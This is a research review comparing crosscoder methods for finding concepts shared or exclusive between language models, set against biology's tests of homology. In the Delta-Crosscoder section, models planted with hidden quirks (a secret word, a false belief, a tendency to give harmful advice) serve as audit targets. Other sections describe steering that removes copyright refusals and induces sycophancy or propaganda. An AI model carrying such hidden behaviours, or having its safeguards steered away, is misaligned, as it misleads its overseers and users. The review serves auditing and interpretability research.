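Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tested shared latents through behaviour instead. They took a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B flatter the user and found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it. They then averaged the same latents' decoder vectors in Qwen3 8B, giving more weight to latents that were closer to the Llama direction. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter the user too. This is good evidence that the shared latents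 are generally meaningful matches between the two models, but averaging ten of them could hide a few false matches.

### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed setting aside some latents for what the models share. In their crosscoders, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. A simulation suggested that when latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to explain more of its one model's activity to be kept. The difference in frequency appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 for 450.

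The researchers therefore designated about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same decoder vector in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual sparsity penalty. It can therefore be active often and account for much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret. In a comparison of a base model with a fine-tuned one, most of the exclusive latents related to tool use and chatbot behaviour.

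Using a single decoder vector for both models is less natural when they were trained separately, because it assumes that a concept points the same way in both. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the recommended penalty gave poor reconstructions of their two models, and they had to raise it to about 70% of the usual level. Their designated latents had cosines of about 1, but the method forces this, so it isn't evidence about the models.

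Some of the other latents they classed as shared had cosines near −1, which arbitrary coordinates would not explain. One possible cause is the designated latents themselves. If a concept has direction p in one model and q in the other, then

p = (p + q)/2 + (p − q)/2

q = (p + q)/2 − (p − q)/2

A designated latent could supply the common part, (p + q)/2, and an ordinary latent with opposite decoder vectors could supply the rest. One shared concept would then take up two latents, neither of which would point in the concept's direction in either model.

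Chaudhari and colleagues counted 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense one and 18,940 shared. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer concepts of its own. But they counted a latent as exclusive if its shorter decoder vector was up to 60% as long as the longer one, while Minder and colleagues used a limit of 20%. The latents also did not fall into three clear groups, so the totals depend heavily on the cutoff.

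### Dedicated latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves latents for what the models do not share. It divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. The reconstructions are

x̂ᴬ = sum of cᵢfᵢᴬ over the A latents and the shared latents

x̂ᴮ = sum of cᵢfᵢᴮ over the B latents and the shared latents

Training minimises ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖², with BatchTopK for sparsity and a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped activating. The A latents have no decoder vector in B, so reducing B's error cannot turn them into shared latents.

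The researchers first tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random affine map to the second model's directions. A concept counted as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine above 0.8 with its true direction. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the dedicated design had the shortest delay. It also recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts.

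The dictionary with dedicated latents usually produced more false exclusives as well. Some of its dedicated latents stood for shared concepts, and others matched no concept at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a dangerous concept in a safety audit is worse than checking a harmless one.

The trade-off comes partly from the design. In the main experiments, each model had 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, dedicated to it. These count as exclusive by definition, so even two identical models would have thousands of latents labelled exclusive. A shared concept can also occupy one dedicated latent in each model, as in latent decoupling. The researchers found such pairs in early trials on base and fine-tuned models. The number of dedicated latents therefore doesn't measure how different two models are.

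### Scoring exclusivity

Real models have no list of true concepts to check against, so Jiralerspong and Bricken developed an exclusivity score. They fitted an affine map between the two models' activations, as in model stitching, to convert a latent's decoder vector from one model to the other. They then steered each model with its own version of the vector while it answered open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?". Claude Opus rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. They tested only latents that were interpretable and clearly affected the model they came from.

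For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, scores for the dedicated latents clustered towards the maximum of 5. The standard crosscoder's 500 most exclusive latents for each model also included many that scored 5, but more that scored 1. Scores for shared latents were nearly the same in both designs.

A high score can also mean that the map failed. One latent that scored 5 made Llama describe floating islands but made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Qwen probably has a concept of a floating island. A map fitted to minimise average error may transfer rare directions poorly, and Chen and colleagues' stitching maps also transferred some directions much better than others.

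The published formula may make this worse because it adds the map's constant shift to the converted vector. The shift is needed to convert a point in activation space but not a direction, and it gives every converted vector the same extra component. That component might explain why Qwen repeated phrases about "the user" when the researchers steered it with two unrelated latents. A useful check would be to convert directions for concepts that both models are known to have and count how many score 5.

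### Political alignment and copyright

The most striking latents in the comparison of Llama and Qwen were political. One of Qwen's dedicated latents related to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when steered positively with this latent and a more truthful answer when steered negatively. Narrower latents related to Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and criticism of Chinese lending as "debt-trap diplomacy". One of Llama's dedicated latents represented American exceptionalism and made the model claim that the United States is superior to other countries.

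The second comparison paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In the OpenAI model, one latent made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another controlled refusals over copyright. Strengthening the copyright latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. The DeepSeek model had its own latent for Communist Party alignment. Since that model is built on Qwen3 8B, it may have inherited the concept, in which case this is not an independent replication.

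Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder three times with different random starts. All the main latents scored 5 for exclusivity. The broad Communist Party latent appeared in every run, but American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese topics each appeared in only two. A standard crosscoder found only one broad and less exclusive version of the Communist Party latent.

Most of the dedicated latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers found the interesting ones by having a language model flag descriptions that sounded potentially harmful, then testing those latents by steering. They had expected political differences from earlier work, but had not known about the copyright latent. They recommend the method as a first screen, which suits this evidence, since the method does not give a reliable inventory of what each model has.

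Jiralerspong and Bricken also use "exclusive" in a narrow sense. They claim that Qwen has a direction for Communist Party alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama has no information about the party's positions. This is evidence of an idiosyncratic representation, but the concept itself could still be shared.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic creates a different difficulty. It may change the activations so little that a crosscoder can ignore the change and still reconstruct both models well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training the crosscoder to reconstruct the difference between the models as well. If A is the base model and B the fine-tuned one, the extra term in the loss is

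‖(xᴮ − xᴬ) − Σ cᵢ(fᵢᴮ − fᵢᴬ)‖²

where the sum covers only the latents not designated as shared. Those make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are designated as shared and have a larger allowance of active latents, so they can account for what the models have in common without absorbing the differences. The training text also includes 200,000 prompts, half answered by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one. Both models read all the answers, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

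Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models, each trained to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they steered with the three non-shared latents that had the most exclusive decoder lengths. They found a latent related to the peculiarity in all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared latents and no more than five for standard BatchTopK crosscoders.

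The evidence on false exclusives is less convincing. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive when a method finds no relevant latent in a model, which most people would call a miss. For most of the models, only the first of the three latents had a systematic effect on behaviour, so the other two would be false positives by the usual definition.

They also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive. The dedicated-feature design could not pass this test, because it fixes its labels in advance. But the test is easy for Delta-Crosscoder, because identical models have no difference to reconstruct, and the extra term therefore pushes each latent's two decoder vectors together. Two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless data in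 a different order would be a harder test, because the order alone would make their activations differ slightly.

Many of the latents Delta-Crosscoder found could also steer the base model. In the baking example, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed when steered with the latent. The base model's later layers could evidently already respond to that direction, and fine-tuning may only have made it active more often. By Jiralerspong and Bricken's exclusivity score, a latent that steers both models the same way would count as shared, even if its decoder vector is much longer in one of them. Anyone who calls a latent exclusive should therefore say whether the claim is based on decoder lengths or on steering.

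## How do biologists tell homology from analogy?

A latent can be correctly labeled "shared" whether two models inherited the concept or acquired it separately. Biologists have long had to distinguish these two cases in body parts, and they call inherited similarity homology and separately acquired similarity convergence, or analogy. They first told the two apart using rules for comparing skeletons and embryos, but now rely mainly on evolutionary trees.

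### From Owen to Lankester

The British anatomist Richard Owen defined both terms in 1843, sixteen years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He defined a homologue as the "same organ" in different animals, however much its shape and use vary, and an analogue as a part that does the same job as a part in another animal. Two parts could be both. The wings of a bird and a bat are analogues because both serve for flight, and homologues because both are forelimbs. A human arm and a whale's flipper are only homologues, while the wings of a bird and a butterfly are only analogues.

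Owen's definition leaves open how to recognise the "same" organ. Brigandt, in *Homology*, describes two criteria that anatomists were already using. The French anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire held that homologous parts keep their position relative to their neighbours, even if their shape and function change. He used this to identify the wishbone in fishes, though others thought only birds had one. The embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer counted parts as the same if they developed from the same precursor. He therefore denied that an insect's air tubes and a vertebrate's windpipe are the same organ.

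After Darwin, biologists explained this sameness by common descent, and then began to define homology as resemblance due to common descent. In 1870 the zoologist E. Ray Lankester proposed the word "homogeny" for resemblance due to a common ancestor and "homoplasy" for resemblance with other causes. Only "homoplasy" caught on, and it now covers convergence, parallelism and reversal to an ancestral condition, according to Minelli and Fusco. Brigandt argues that the new definition of homology changed little in practice. Zoologists still identified homologies by position and development, and drew evolutionary trees afterwards.

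### Remane's criteria

In 1952 the German zoologist Adolf Remane set out three main criteria for recognising a homology:

- Position: the parts occupy the same place in a comparable arrangement of parts.
- Special quality: the parts agree in many details of structure.
- Intermediate forms: a series of forms connects the parts, even if they look different or lie in different places. The series can come from fossils, living species or stages of an embryo.

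The mammalian ear shows why the last criterion is useful. The stapes, a small bone in the middle ear, is homologous to the hyomandibula, a jaw bone in fishes (Mabee, Balhoff and colleagues, 2019, *A Logical Model of Homology for Comparative Biology*). The other two middle-ear bones develop from structures that form jaw bones in lizards, and fossils record the change. Someone who compared only the adult bones could easily miss these connections.

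The criteria can conflict. In the late nineteenth century, adult anatomy suggested that the paired fins of fishes came from gill arches, while embryos suggested folds along the body. Brigandt writes that zoologists never resolved this conflict of methods, and that many younger researchers moved into experimental embryology instead. The criteria also cannot rule out convergence, because two lineages can modify the same part in similar ways.

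### Patterson's three tests

In 1982 the palaeontologist Colin Patterson treated every claim of homology as a hypothesis that must pass three tests.

- Similarity: the two parts must resemble each other in structure, position or development.
- Conjunction: the two parts must not occur together in one organism. Patterson's example was angels. Anatomists regard human arms and bird wings as homologous, but the discovery of an angel, with both arms and wings, would refute this.
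- Congruence: the trait must pick out a group of species that other traits also pick out. For example, hair and milk glands both pick out mammals.

Each test has two outcomes, so there are eight possible combinations. Patterson gave each one a name.

| Relation | Similarity | Conjunction | Congruence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homology | Pass | Pass | Pass | Bird and bat wings, as forelimbs |
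| Homonomy | Pass | Fail | Pass | A bat's wing and its own hind leg |
| Complement | Fail | Pass | Pass | Having a backbone and lacking one |
| Two homologies | Fail | Fail | Pass | Hair and milk glands |
| Parallelism | Pass | Pass | Fail | The reduced wings of flightless rails on different islands |
| Homoeosis | Pass | Fail | Fail | A mutant fly's normal leg and a leg that grows in place of its antenna |
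| Convergence | Fail | Pass | Fail | Bird and bat wings, as wings |
| Endoparasitism | Fail | Fail | Fail | A tapeworm's suckers and its host's teeth |

Homology and parallelism differ only in congruence, so similarity between two parts, however close, cannot by itself show which relation holds.

### Bird and bat wings

The wings of birds and bats pass all three tests as forelimbs. Both have one bone in the upper arm, two in the forearm, a wrist, and digits. No bird or bat has a pair of forelegs as well as wings. Limbs of this kind also distinguish the tetrapods (amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals) from other animals, as many other traits do.

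Bird and bat forelimbs fail two of the tests for homology when compared as wings. A bird's wing consists of feathers on an arm with a few partly fused digits, while a bat's is a sheet of skin stretched between long fingers, so the resemblance is superficial. To test congruence, biologists place the trait on an evolutionary tree and count the changes that each hypothesis requires. Suppose the tree has six animals, with birds closest to crocodiles and then lizards, and bats closest to horses and then kangaroos.

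| Hypothesis | Gains of wings | Losses of wings | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common ancestor of all six had wings | 1 | 4 (crocodiles, lizards, horses, kangaroos) | 5 |
| Wings arose separately in birds and bats | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Parsimony favours the hypothesis with fewer changes, so the wings are a case of convergence. Adding wingless branches to the tree can increase the first total but not the second.

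If the two kinds of wing had matched in detail, biologists would have called them parallel. The reduced wings of island rails count as parallel because they are very similar even though each flightless species descends from birds that could fly. A bat's wing and hind leg share a plan of one bone, then two bones, then digits, and both limbs identify the same group, the tetrapods, but they occur in the same animal. Patterson called this homonomy, and most biologists now call it serial homology.

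McCune and Schimenti conclude in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* (2012) that a complete claim of homology must name both the trait and the group. For example, bird and bat wings are homologous as tetrapod forelimbs, but they are not homologous as wings in any group.

### Why congruence decides

Hejnol and Lowe (2015), in *Embracing the comparative approach*, describe a two-step test of homology. Similarity first suggests a "primary" homology, which becomes "secondary" only if it also passes the congruence test. They repeat the systematist Mário de Pinna's question of what we would conclude if bats turned out to be the closest relatives of birds. We would probably change our minds and decide that their wings were homologous and that their common ancestor had wings too, even though we had learned nothing new about the wings themselves.

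Agnarsson and Coddington (2008), in *Quantitative tests of primary homology*, argue that similarity can be used to test a proposed homology as well as to suggest one. They say closer study can strengthen or weaken a claim of similarity before anyone considers congruence. They add that congruence tests only the states of a character, not the character itself. In the wing example, the tree can show whether forelimbs became wings once or twice, but the count assumes that a wing and a horse's foreleg are states of the same part. If that assumption is wrong, the count is unreliable, so the claim of similarity needs its own test.

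### Why molecules reverse the order

In 1988 Patterson extended the tests to DNA and protein sequences and argued that similarity is the decisive test for these, because long sequences are very unlikely to match by chance. If all 20 amino acids were equally common, two unrelated proteins of 100 amino acids would match at about five positions on average, and the probability of at least 40 matches would be about 1 in 10²⁵. Anatomists have no comparable way to calculate the probability that two wings resemble each other by chance. Patterson knew of no molecular equivalent of convergence.

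The other two tests, conjunction and congruence, then distinguish kinds of homology. The genes for human alpha and beta haemoglobin fail conjunction because one person has both, but they descend from a single gene that was duplicated long ago, and biologists call such genes paralogous. A gene that passes from one species of bacterium to another fails congruence because its history differs from the rest of the genome's. It is still homologous to the gene it was copied from, and biologists call this relation xenology. In anatomy, by contrast, a trait that fails congruence is not a homology.

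But a low probability of chance matches does not rule out convergence. The demands of a protein's function could in principle make unrelated sequences alike, as Theobald (2011) points out in *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*. Patterson himself acknowledged that measuring similarity is not necessarily the same as testing homology.

Theobald compared statistical models in which all life shares one ancestor with models in which it has several. Critics replied that his method would favour common ancestry for any sufficiently similar sequences. But he found that, for proteins shared by all life, the nested pattern of resemblance, with small groups inside larger ones, affected the result much more than overall similarity did. When different parts of the data supported conflicting groups, his tests favoured separate ancestry even for highly similar sequences.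 His results suggest that congruence matters for molecules too, at least when testing whether they have a common origin.

### De Beer's problem

Many biologists hoped that embryology or genetics would eventually provide a direct test of homology. In *Homology, an Unsolved Problem* (1971), the British embryologist Gavin de Beer argued that neither could. Faunes, Botelho and colleagues (2015), in *On the hodological criterion for homology*, list his main conclusions:

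- homologous structures can come from different parts of the egg or embryo;
- different signals in the embryo can trigger their development;
- the same genes can control structures that are not homologous;
- different genes can control structures that are homologous.

The gut is homologous across vertebrates, but Brigandt notes that it forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks, the floor in lampreys, and both in amphibians. The bird's wing poses a similar problem. According to Mabee and colleagues, fossils lead many researchers to identify its first digit with the first digit of other vertebrates, but developmental evidence typically conflicts with this.

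The gene Pax6 illustrates de Beer's point about shared genes. It helps to build the eyes of both vertebrates and cephalopods (squid and octopuses), but their common ancestor did not have eyes of this kind. McCune and Schimenti explain that the gene is older than either type of eye, and that each lineage independently came to use it in building eyes. The gene is therefore homologous in the two groups even though the eyes are not. When distantly related animals use the same inherited genetic machinery to build different structures, biologists call it deep homology.

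Deep homology can make separately evolved structures look as if they were inherited from a common ancestor. The brains of flies and vertebrates both have three main divisions, and similar genes are active in a similar order from front to back. Mice that lack one of these genes, otx, develop no forebrain or midbrain, but giving them the fly's version partly repairs the defect. Some biologists concluded that the common ancestor of flies and vertebrates already had a three-part brain.

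Hejnol and Lowe reject that conclusion because it fails the congruence test. Arthropods belong to a larger group of moulting animals, and the earliest branches of that group consist mostly of worms with an undivided, ring-shaped brain. The group's ancestor probably had such a brain too, so the three-part brain would have evolved later, among the arthropods. If it were older, it would have to have been lost repeatedly without leaving a trace in living species or fossils.

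The genetic evidence is also weaker than it looks. A nematode version of a related gene partly repairs the corresponding defect in flies, although nematodes have no three-part brain. In acorn worms, which have no brain, the genes that divide up the vertebrate brain are active in almost the same order along the body. Hejnol and Lowe's argument depends on a fairly recent evolutionary tree, and researchers still disagree about brain anatomy in tardigrades, close relatives of the arthropods. But the acorn worms show that animals can keep this pattern of gene activity without the brain it helps build in other animals.

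One response to de Beer is to look for a network of interacting genes instead of a single gene. The biologist Günter Wagner proposed that a homologous structure has a core "character identity network" that stays the same while other parts of its development change. McCune and Schimenti accept the idea but add two conditions. The network has to pass the congruence test too, meaning it is conserved across the same group of species as the structure, and experiments have to show that it gives the structure its identity.

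### The bird and mammal forebrain

Researchers still disagree about the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it is the six-layered neocortex. In birds, most of it is the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), where neurons form clusters instead of layers.

Early studies traced the nerve fibres that carry sensory information into the DVR and found circuits much like those of the neocortex, which suggested that the two structures were homologous. Later studies of which genes are active in embryos instead matched the DVR to the claustrum and amygdala, other parts of the mammalian brain. Both kinds of evidence were mixed. Some studies of connections in reptiles also matched the DVR to the amygdala, and newer genetic studies found markers of particular neocortical layers in the DVR.

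Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how the circuits develop in chicks, mice and geckos. They injected a chemical that labels newly formed cells to find out when each type of neuron appears. The neurons that receive sensory input form first in the chick's DVR, but form after other neurons in the mouse's neocortex. The excitatory neurons of the two structures also come from different regions of the embryo and have different patterns of gene activity, although the inhibitory neurons are much more alike.

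The researchers conclude that the brain circuits evolved separately in birds and mammals and converged on a similar function. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the result to the wings of birds and bats.

That conclusion depends on the assumption, stated by Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, that homologous circuits must share a developmental programme. De Beer's example of the gut shows that homologous organs don't always share one. The researchers reply that the assumption does hold for another brain structure, the cerebellum, where the order of development is tightly conserved. But mammals, birds and other reptiles all have a similar three-stage sensory circuit. If the trait is just having such a circuit, counting changes on the evolutionary tree would probably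 favour a single origin. The case for convergence is stronger if the trait includes how the circuit develops.

Gene activity in adults can also mislead. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that it converges between parts of the bird pallium with different embryonic origins. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) describes the competing accounts of forebrain homology as unresolved.

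### Matching the criterion to the trait

Faunes and colleagues argue that much of this dispute comes from mixing two levels, cell types and the structures that contain them. "Neocortex" and "amygdala" are names for large groups of neurons, and each group is identified by its connections with the rest of the nervous system. They therefore propose using connections to judge whether these structures are homologous, which they call the hodological criterion. Similar gene activity may show that two types of cell are homologous, but not that the structures containing them are.

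Several of the findings could therefore be true together. Birds and mammals could have inherited the same inhibitory neurons but evolved their sensory circuits independently. Brigandt also stresses that genes, development and anatomy can evolve separately, so homology at one level does not establish homology at another.

But the hodological criterion doesn't show whether a circuit was inherited. Faunes and colleagues accept this because they treat a trait's presence in the common ancestor as relevant to explaining a homology but not to defining it. They would therefore count some traits that evolved in parallel as homologous. Anyone who defines homology by descent has to match the criterion to the trait and then check that the trait passes the congruence test at the level where it was defined.

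### Is congruence circular?

Biologists use shared traits to build an evolutionary tree, then use the tree to decide which traits are homologous. Critics object that this is circular, since a trait used to build the tree may fit it for that reason alone.

Part of the objection is that if homology is defined as similarity due to common ancestry, it seems unable to serve as evidence for common ancestry. Evolving Thoughts' *homology 3*, a blog post on the history of the concept, replies that this confuses an observation with its explanation. Anatomists had recognised homologies before Darwin, and common descent was a later explanation for them. This reply defends the concept of homology but not the congruence test.

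A better defence of the test is that a tree depends on many traits, and any of them can fail. *Icon 3 — Homology*, from the US National Center for Science Education, explains that biologists test many features against the genealogy at the same time. Wings could be included in the data for the six animals above and still fail the test, because hair, milk glands and ear bones all group bats with horses and kangaroos. A researcher can also remove wings from the data, rebuild the tree and check whether the result changes.

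Molecular data provide a further check. Hejnol and Lowe point out that gene and protein sequences are largely independent of anatomy. A tree built from sequences can therefore test a claim about wings or brains without using any anatomical trait.

These replies answer the charge of strict circularity, but the test can still go wrong. Traits that evolve together are not independent evidence. For example, warm blood and a four-chambered heart both group birds with mammals, but both probably evolved separately in the two lineages to support an active life. Sequences can also mislead. In long-branch attraction, species with rapidly changing sequences look closely related because their sequences share many chance matches. Hejnol and Lowe suggest that this error explains why earlier studies put rotifers, flatworms and several other small animals into a single group, which newer methods split up.

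Independent sets of traits are evidence of common ancestry if they produce the same groups more often than they would by chance. A tree alone is not evidence because, as Theobald adds, biologists can build one from any data, even random sequences.

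## What would the tests of homology require of a concept in a model?

Biologists apply Patterson's tests to two parts found in two organisms. The closest equivalent for AI models is a pair of latents, one from each of two models, that may represent the same concept. The tests of similarity, conjunction and congruence broadly carry over to latents, as do the older criteria of position and intermediate forms. A match between latents should also hold under a different interpretation method, which is a test that biology does not supply. Latents need it because they exist only in the output of an interpretation method, whereas an anatomist can examine a bone directly.

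Researchers already make most of the measurements these tests need, though usually for other purposes. Combining them to decide whether two models inherited a concept is a proposal.

| Test | What to measure | Published practice or proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Whether the same passages activate both latents, and whether steering with each has the same effect | Published practice |
| Conjunction | Whether one model contains separate counterparts of both latents | Proposal, though researchers do report split latents |
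| Congruence | Whether the models that have the concept form one lineage | Proposal |
| Connectivity | Whether the concept has the same role in the same circuit | Published for some circuits, a proposal for matched latents |
| Continuity | Whether the concept can be followed through training checkpoints to a common ancestor | Published within one training run, a proposal for families of models |
| Change of method | Whether the match recurs with a different kind of dictionary, or with none | Published as an occasional check, a proposal as a requirement |

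### Similarity in activity and effect

Two latents are similar if the same inputs activate them and they have the same effect on the output. Correlating their activations tests the first condition, and steering each model with its own latent's decoder vector tests the second.

The result depends on how closely the researcher looks. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, the vectors that represent each number before the model processes it further. They put the embeddings in numerical order and looked for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. Patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in every system they examined, including transformers, linear recurrent networks, LSTMs (an older type of recurrent network) and simple word embeddings.

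A period of 10 suggests that a model tracks the last digit. To check this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the last digit from the embedding. In the scores below, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. All the systems learned from the same 10 billion tokens of text.

| System | Repeats every 10 numbers? | Score for reading the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 85 |
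| Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network | Yes | 78 |
| word2vec, a set of word embeddings | Yes | 29 |
| LSTM | Yes | About 0 |
| The frequency of each number in the text, with no model | Yes | About 0 |

The LSTM used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), but a transformer trained with that optimiser still scored 72.

Fu and colleagues prove that the repeating pattern is necessary for reading the last digit but not sufficient. The pattern depends only on the average embedding for each last digit, while the classifier also depends on how widely the numbers spread around that average. Suppose each number has a single coordinate,

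e = last digit + B × (the number without its last digit)

With B = 0.001, the number 23 is at 3.002, and every number ending in 3 lies between 3 and 3.099, so the last digit is easy to read. With B = 1, the last digit is hard to read because 14, 23 and 32 are all at 5. The average positions for successive last digits are one unit apart in both cases, so the pattern of period 10 is equally strong. This pattern was stronger in the LSTM than in the transformer, but the classifier could not detect it because numbers with the same last digit were too spread out.

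The two results also have different causes. The repeating pattern is present in the raw frequencies, probably because people write round numbers more often. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to its frequency, the pattern remained but the classifier did no better than chance. Swapping the numbers between passages, which broke their link to the surrounding words, lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 29. The repeating pattern is better described as a result of shared data, since a table of word counts has it too, although Fu and colleagues call both results convergent evolution.

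The readable last digit is better evidence of independent learning, because transformers trained on no ordinary text, only on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, also developed it. These sums span several tokens, so the model has to add in blocks of three digits and carry. When each number fitted into one token, what the model learned depended on the optimiser and the random start. The numeral system also mattered, since models trained on addition in base 15 had readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

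A researcher who looked only for repeating patterns would have grouped the LSTM with the transformer. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, allowed an LSTM to learn readable digits, so the difference comes from that design feature.

### Moving activations between models

Similar activations need not have similar effects. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested this in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* by moving whole activations from one model to another. He trained a small network to convert a middle-layer activation from the source model into one for the target model. He then checked whether the converted activation for a new question was closer to the target model's own activation for that question than to the other 19 candidates.

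For the causal test, he inserted the converted activation into the target model while it processed the prompt "Answer:" and had it generate 25 tokens. He ran this text through the target model and checked which of the 20 questions it most resembled. As a control, he inserted the activation for a different question. Chance is 5% for every figure below.

| Source and target | Right question from the converted activation | Right question from the text written | The same, with the wrong activation inserted |
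|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5 | 5% | Not tested | Not tested |

The single success is weak evidence. It amounts to 7 of 30 trials, with a p-value of 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. The trials were not fully independent, because they consisted of ten questions, each asked three times.

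Even the successful trials mostly produced no answer to the question. An activation for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, and one for the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that the experiment transferred a "vehicle", the physical carrier of a representation, but not the representation's content.

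The Mistral results show that a good match between activations does not guarantee the same effect. Mistral may still have the concepts involved, since the insertion might have been at the wrong layer, for example, or the compressed version of Mistral might have responded badly to it. A successful transfer is therefore more informative than a failed one. The experiment also transferred whole activations, so it provides little evidence about any single latent.

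### Conjunction and split latents

Patterson's angel would have shown that arms and wings are different parts. The equivalent for latents is a model with a separate counterpart for each candidate. Suppose a researcher matches a latent for tides in model A with one for beaches in model C because the two are usually active on the same passages. If A also has a beach latent, and C also has a tide latent, the match was wrong. To apply the test, the researcher would search each model's dictionary for a second latent that fits the other model's candidate better than the first does.

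The conjunction test can easily go wrong because a dictionary may split one concept into several latents. When Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model, they found a broad Qwen3 8B latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower Chinese political latents. When they reserved only 1% or 3%, they still found the broad latent but missed some of the narrower ones. If another model had only a broad latent, a strict conjunction test would count Qwen's broad and narrow latents as different concepts and reject at least one of the matches, even though the narrower latents might be parts of the broad one.

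Models themselves can also split concepts. In a set of informal notes, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah (2021) describes image networks that detect boundaries between finely detailed and smooth regions. Most have one general kind of detector, while some of the largest have several specialised kinds. Olah considered comparing this to species branching from an ancestor or genes diverging after duplication, but thought neither comparison fitted well.

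Training dictionaries of several sizes on each model, with several random starts, could distinguish the two kinds of splitting. If two latents merge in a smaller dictionary of the same model, the split probably comes from the method. If they stay separate at every size in one model but never in the other, the models themselves probably differ. Comparing groups of latents would also help. Li and colleagues did this in 2015 with units rather than latents, using a clustering algorithm that could match several units in one network to several in another. None of these studies used such a comparison as a conjunction test.

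Two latents that fail the conjunction test could still have a common origin, as the duplicated haemoglobin genes do, so a failure is a reason to look at how the latents formed.

### Congruence and the political latent

To test congruence, a researcher would apply the same method to many models, record which have the concept, and compare that group with a family tree based on other evidence. Any false exclusive would put a model in the wrong group.

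Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Communist Party latent in Qwen3 8B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, and in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B but not in GPT-OSS-20B. The two models with the latent are related, and the other two are outside their family. The pattern is congruent with descent, as the test requires, because one gain of the concept on the branch leading to both Qwen-based models would explain it, whereas separate origins would require two gains.

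Four models are too few to settle the matter. Chinese companies made both models with the latent and American companies made the two without it, so separate training on similar political material would give the same pattern. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the latents came from.

The two models share a common ancestor, the base version of Qwen3 8B. Alibaba trained this version as an assistant, while DeepSeek trained it on reasoning text written by its own larger model. The two models could have inherited the concept through the weights only if the base version already had it. If it didn't, Alibaba and DeepSeek must have added the concept separately.

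| Model to examine next | Result that would favour inheritance through the weights | Result that would favour separate training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base version | The latent is present | The latent is absent |
| The same base version, fine-tuned outside China on unrelated text | The latent is present | The latent is absent |
| Chinese models trained from a new random start | The latent is absent | The latent is present |

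The result could also be mixed. For example, finding the latent in both the base version and unrelated Chinese models would suggest that Chinese developers' pretraining data often produces it and that Qwen's descendants inherit it.

It is also unclear whether the two latents are the same, since each came from a different crosscoder. Measuring the angle between their decoder vectors would be a reasonable check. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested how specific the Qwen latent is by steering Qwen with it on prompts about other countries. The model began writing about the Chinese Communist Party, so the latent does not represent propaganda in general.

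### Connectivity in Transformers and Mamba

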